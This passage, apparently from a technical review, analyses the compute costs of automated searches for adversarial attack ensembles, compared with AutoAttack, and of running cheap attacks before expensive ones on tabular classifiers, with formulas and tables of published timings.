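In Yao and colleagues' test on ULAT, the search took 761 minutes and the attack it found took 226, compared with 818 for AutoAttack. The attack alone was 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack, but the search and attack together took 987 minutes, 1.2 times as long. This total assumes that the search time excludes the final run, which seems to be the case. In another test the search took 1,548 minutes and the finished attack 2,280, so the search time can't have included the attack. They also treat the two separately in their analysis of the worst case.

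ULAT is the most favorable case. With the usual settings, searching for an attack and then running it took longer than AutoAttack on each of the 24 defenses, and 22 times as long on one. The published times add up to 109 hours for AutoAttack, 192 for the searches and 65 for running the attacks they found.

Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on the search time. Let T be the time allowed per image for each attack. Running three attacks on 10,000 images can take at most 30,000T. The first round of choosing each attack takes at most 6,400T, and the later rounds of successive halving at most double this. The whole search therefore takes at most

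3 × 2 × 6,400T = 38,400T,

or 1.28 times the allowed running time, which they round up to 4/3. (They leave out the time for choosing the surrogate model, which they consider negligible.)

The bound is based on the time the attack is allowed, not the time it takes. On ULAT, T was three seconds, so the finished attack could have run for 1,500 minutes and the search for up to 2,000. The attack took only 226 minutes, so the search could take more than three times as long as the attack and still stay within the bound. The ratio of search time to attack time also depends on the number of test images. Using 1,000 images instead of 10,000 would cut the attack's running time by a factor of ten, but the search would still try the same number of candidates on the same small samples.

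A shorter search may be nearly as good. Yao and colleagues halved the initial sample to 50 images, which roughly halves the search time, and average robust accuracy on eight defenses rose only from 9.96% to 10.12%. When they added eight useless attacks and four useless losses to the pool, the average was 10.30% with the usual 64 trials and 9.97% with 96. These small differences may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that a larger pool doesn't require a proportionally longer search.

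Cutting the time limit per image is riskier. Adversarially trained k-winners-take-all looked robust with a one-second limit but not with a 30-second limit, which increased the total time for searching and running attacks from under five hours to 64. Apart from enforcing this limit, the program doesn't use running time to compare attacks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore spend a lot of time on slow attacks even when a fast one exists.

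### Costs paid in advance

Nearly all of AutoAE's computation goes into recording how each attack in the pool performs, and the search itself takes almost none. Liu, Peng and Tang tested each attack at eight different run lengths, which accounts for much of this work. If every length needs its own run, the five ℓ∞ attacks take 11,340 steps per image, compared with 633 for the finished ensemble. If each shorter run were just the start of the longest one, the longest runs alone would supply all the results, in a total of 2,520 steps. This doesn't work for APGD, because its schedule depends on the planned number of steps.

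Scionis and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all runs the same schedule. One run of 1,000 queries gives them the results for every length from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, while separate runs would take 5,500 queries. Their preparation was still large because the pool was. For ℓ∞, 60 runs of 1,000 queries on 1,000 images and 17 models come to

60 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 17 = 1.02 billion queries.

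This equals 85 tests with their largest ensemble on 1,000 images. The figure excludes the pool's runs on the 13 held-out models, which they used to measure how close the ensembles came to the frontier. Most of the preparation is done only once, since adding an attack to the pool later requires running only that attack.

### When a search pays for itself

Whether such costs are worth paying depends on how often people reuse the result. Let S be the search time, R the running time of the finished attack and A the running time of AutoAttack. On n models, one search followed by reuse takes S + nR, and AutoAttack takes nA. The search saves time once

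n > S / (A − R).

For example, the search by Mao and colleagues took 72 hours. Their chains took about ten minutes on 4,000 images, or roughly half an hour on 10,000, so R is about half an hour. If AutoAttack is six times slower, A is about three hours.

| Models tested | AutoAttack on each | One search, then reuse | A new search for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 72.5 hours | 72.5 hours |
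| 10 | 30 hours | 77 hours | 725 hours |
| 29 | 87 hours | 86.5 hours | 2,102.5 hours |
| 100 | 300 hours | 122 hours | 7,250 hours |

Searching once and reusing the resulting chain of attacks takes no more total time than AutoAttack by the 29th model. If the chain were only three times faster than AutoAttack, reaching that point would take more than 72 models. Running a new search for each model always takes longer than AutoAttack, because each search alone takes 24 times as long.

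On 100 models, new searches would take 7,128 more hours than reuse, or almost 300 days on one GPU. They would lower measured robust accuracy by perhaps another tenth of a point, judging by the six extra models on which Mao and colleagues compared the two approaches. For ordinary adversarially trained models, that is a poor use of computing time. On a model with an unusual defense, the reused chain might fail badly, which would make a new search worth the three extra days per model.

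The search by Yao and colleagues would make up for its running time sooner if the attacks it finds could be reused. The attack for ULAT ran 592 minutes faster than AutoAttack, so using it on two models of similar size would save more time than the 761-minute search took. However, Yao and colleagues ran a new search for every defense and didn't test whether an attack found for one works as well against another. They suggest that a future version could learn from earlier searches.

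Anyone who downloads a published chain or ensemble spends time only on running it, so it can save them time from the first model they test. The same is true of AutoAttack. Its zero in the search column does not include the time and experiments that Croce and Hein needed to design it.

### Cheap attacks first

An evaluator can lower the running cost of an ensemble by starting with its cheapest attacks and using the expensive ones only on inputs that survive. The order doesn't affect an ensemble's measured robust accuracy. If the cheap attack costs c₁ per input, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one breaks a share b of the inputs, the total cost per input is

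c₁ + (1 − b)c₂.

This is less than c₂ whenever b is greater than c₁/c₂. For example, an attack that takes a hundredth as much compute as the next one is worth running first if it breaks more than 1% of the inputs.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) applies this idea to tabular data, such as loan applications, where each input is a row of values. (Its method and that of Mao and colleagues are both called CAA.) An altered row must stay within a perturbation budget and also obey rules. For example, some values can't change, and others must agree with a formula. The attack that needs less compute, CAPGD, is a version of APGD that penalizes rule violations and repairs some of them after each step. The one that needs more compute, MOEVA, is a multi-objective genetic algorithm that evolves altered rows, whereas the genetic algorithm of Mao and colleagues evolves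 chains of attacks.

Simonetto and colleagues tested five network architectures on each of four datasets. These are five of the 20 results:

| Data and architecture | Accuracy before attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | Both | Time, MOEVA alone | Time, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 s | 10 s |
| Phishing sites, RLN | 94.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 74 s | 19 s |
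| Intensive-care patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 s | 25 s |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 s | 57 s |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 107 s | 116 s |

The combination of CAPGD and MOEVA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, but over all 20 settings it saved 25% (1,266 seconds compared with 1,696). On the botnet data, where CAPGD broke nothing, the combination was slower on all five models. It was never weaker than MOEVA alone, and was often stronger because each attack broke inputs that the other missed.

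The actual savings were also smaller than the formula predicts. In the first row, CAPGD took one second and left almost no inputs for MOEVA to attack, so the combination should have taken between one and two seconds, but it took ten. Part of the running time evidently doesn't shrink with the number of surviving inputs.

An early attack is useful only if it breaks inputs that the next fast attack would miss, or breaks them with less computation. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the method, ran an older gradient attack, CPGD, before CAPGD and MOEVA. The 2024 version leaves out CPGD, after Simonetto and colleagues found that CAPGD broke all 132 inputs that CPGD broke and thousands more. They also left out a slow search called BF*, which would have broken only five more inputs. On the patient data, BF* took almost three hours against TabNet, while the combination took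 25 seconds.

This ordering saves the least time on the most robust models, because most inputs survive the fast attacks and go on to the slow one. Cutting the slow attack short saves time on these models too, but it can overstate their robustness. On the botnet data, RLN kept 94.0% accuracy after the usual 100 rounds of genetic search. Simonetto and colleagues found that its accuracy fell below 40% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. If time grows in proportion to rounds, the 1,000-round search would take about 15 minutes.
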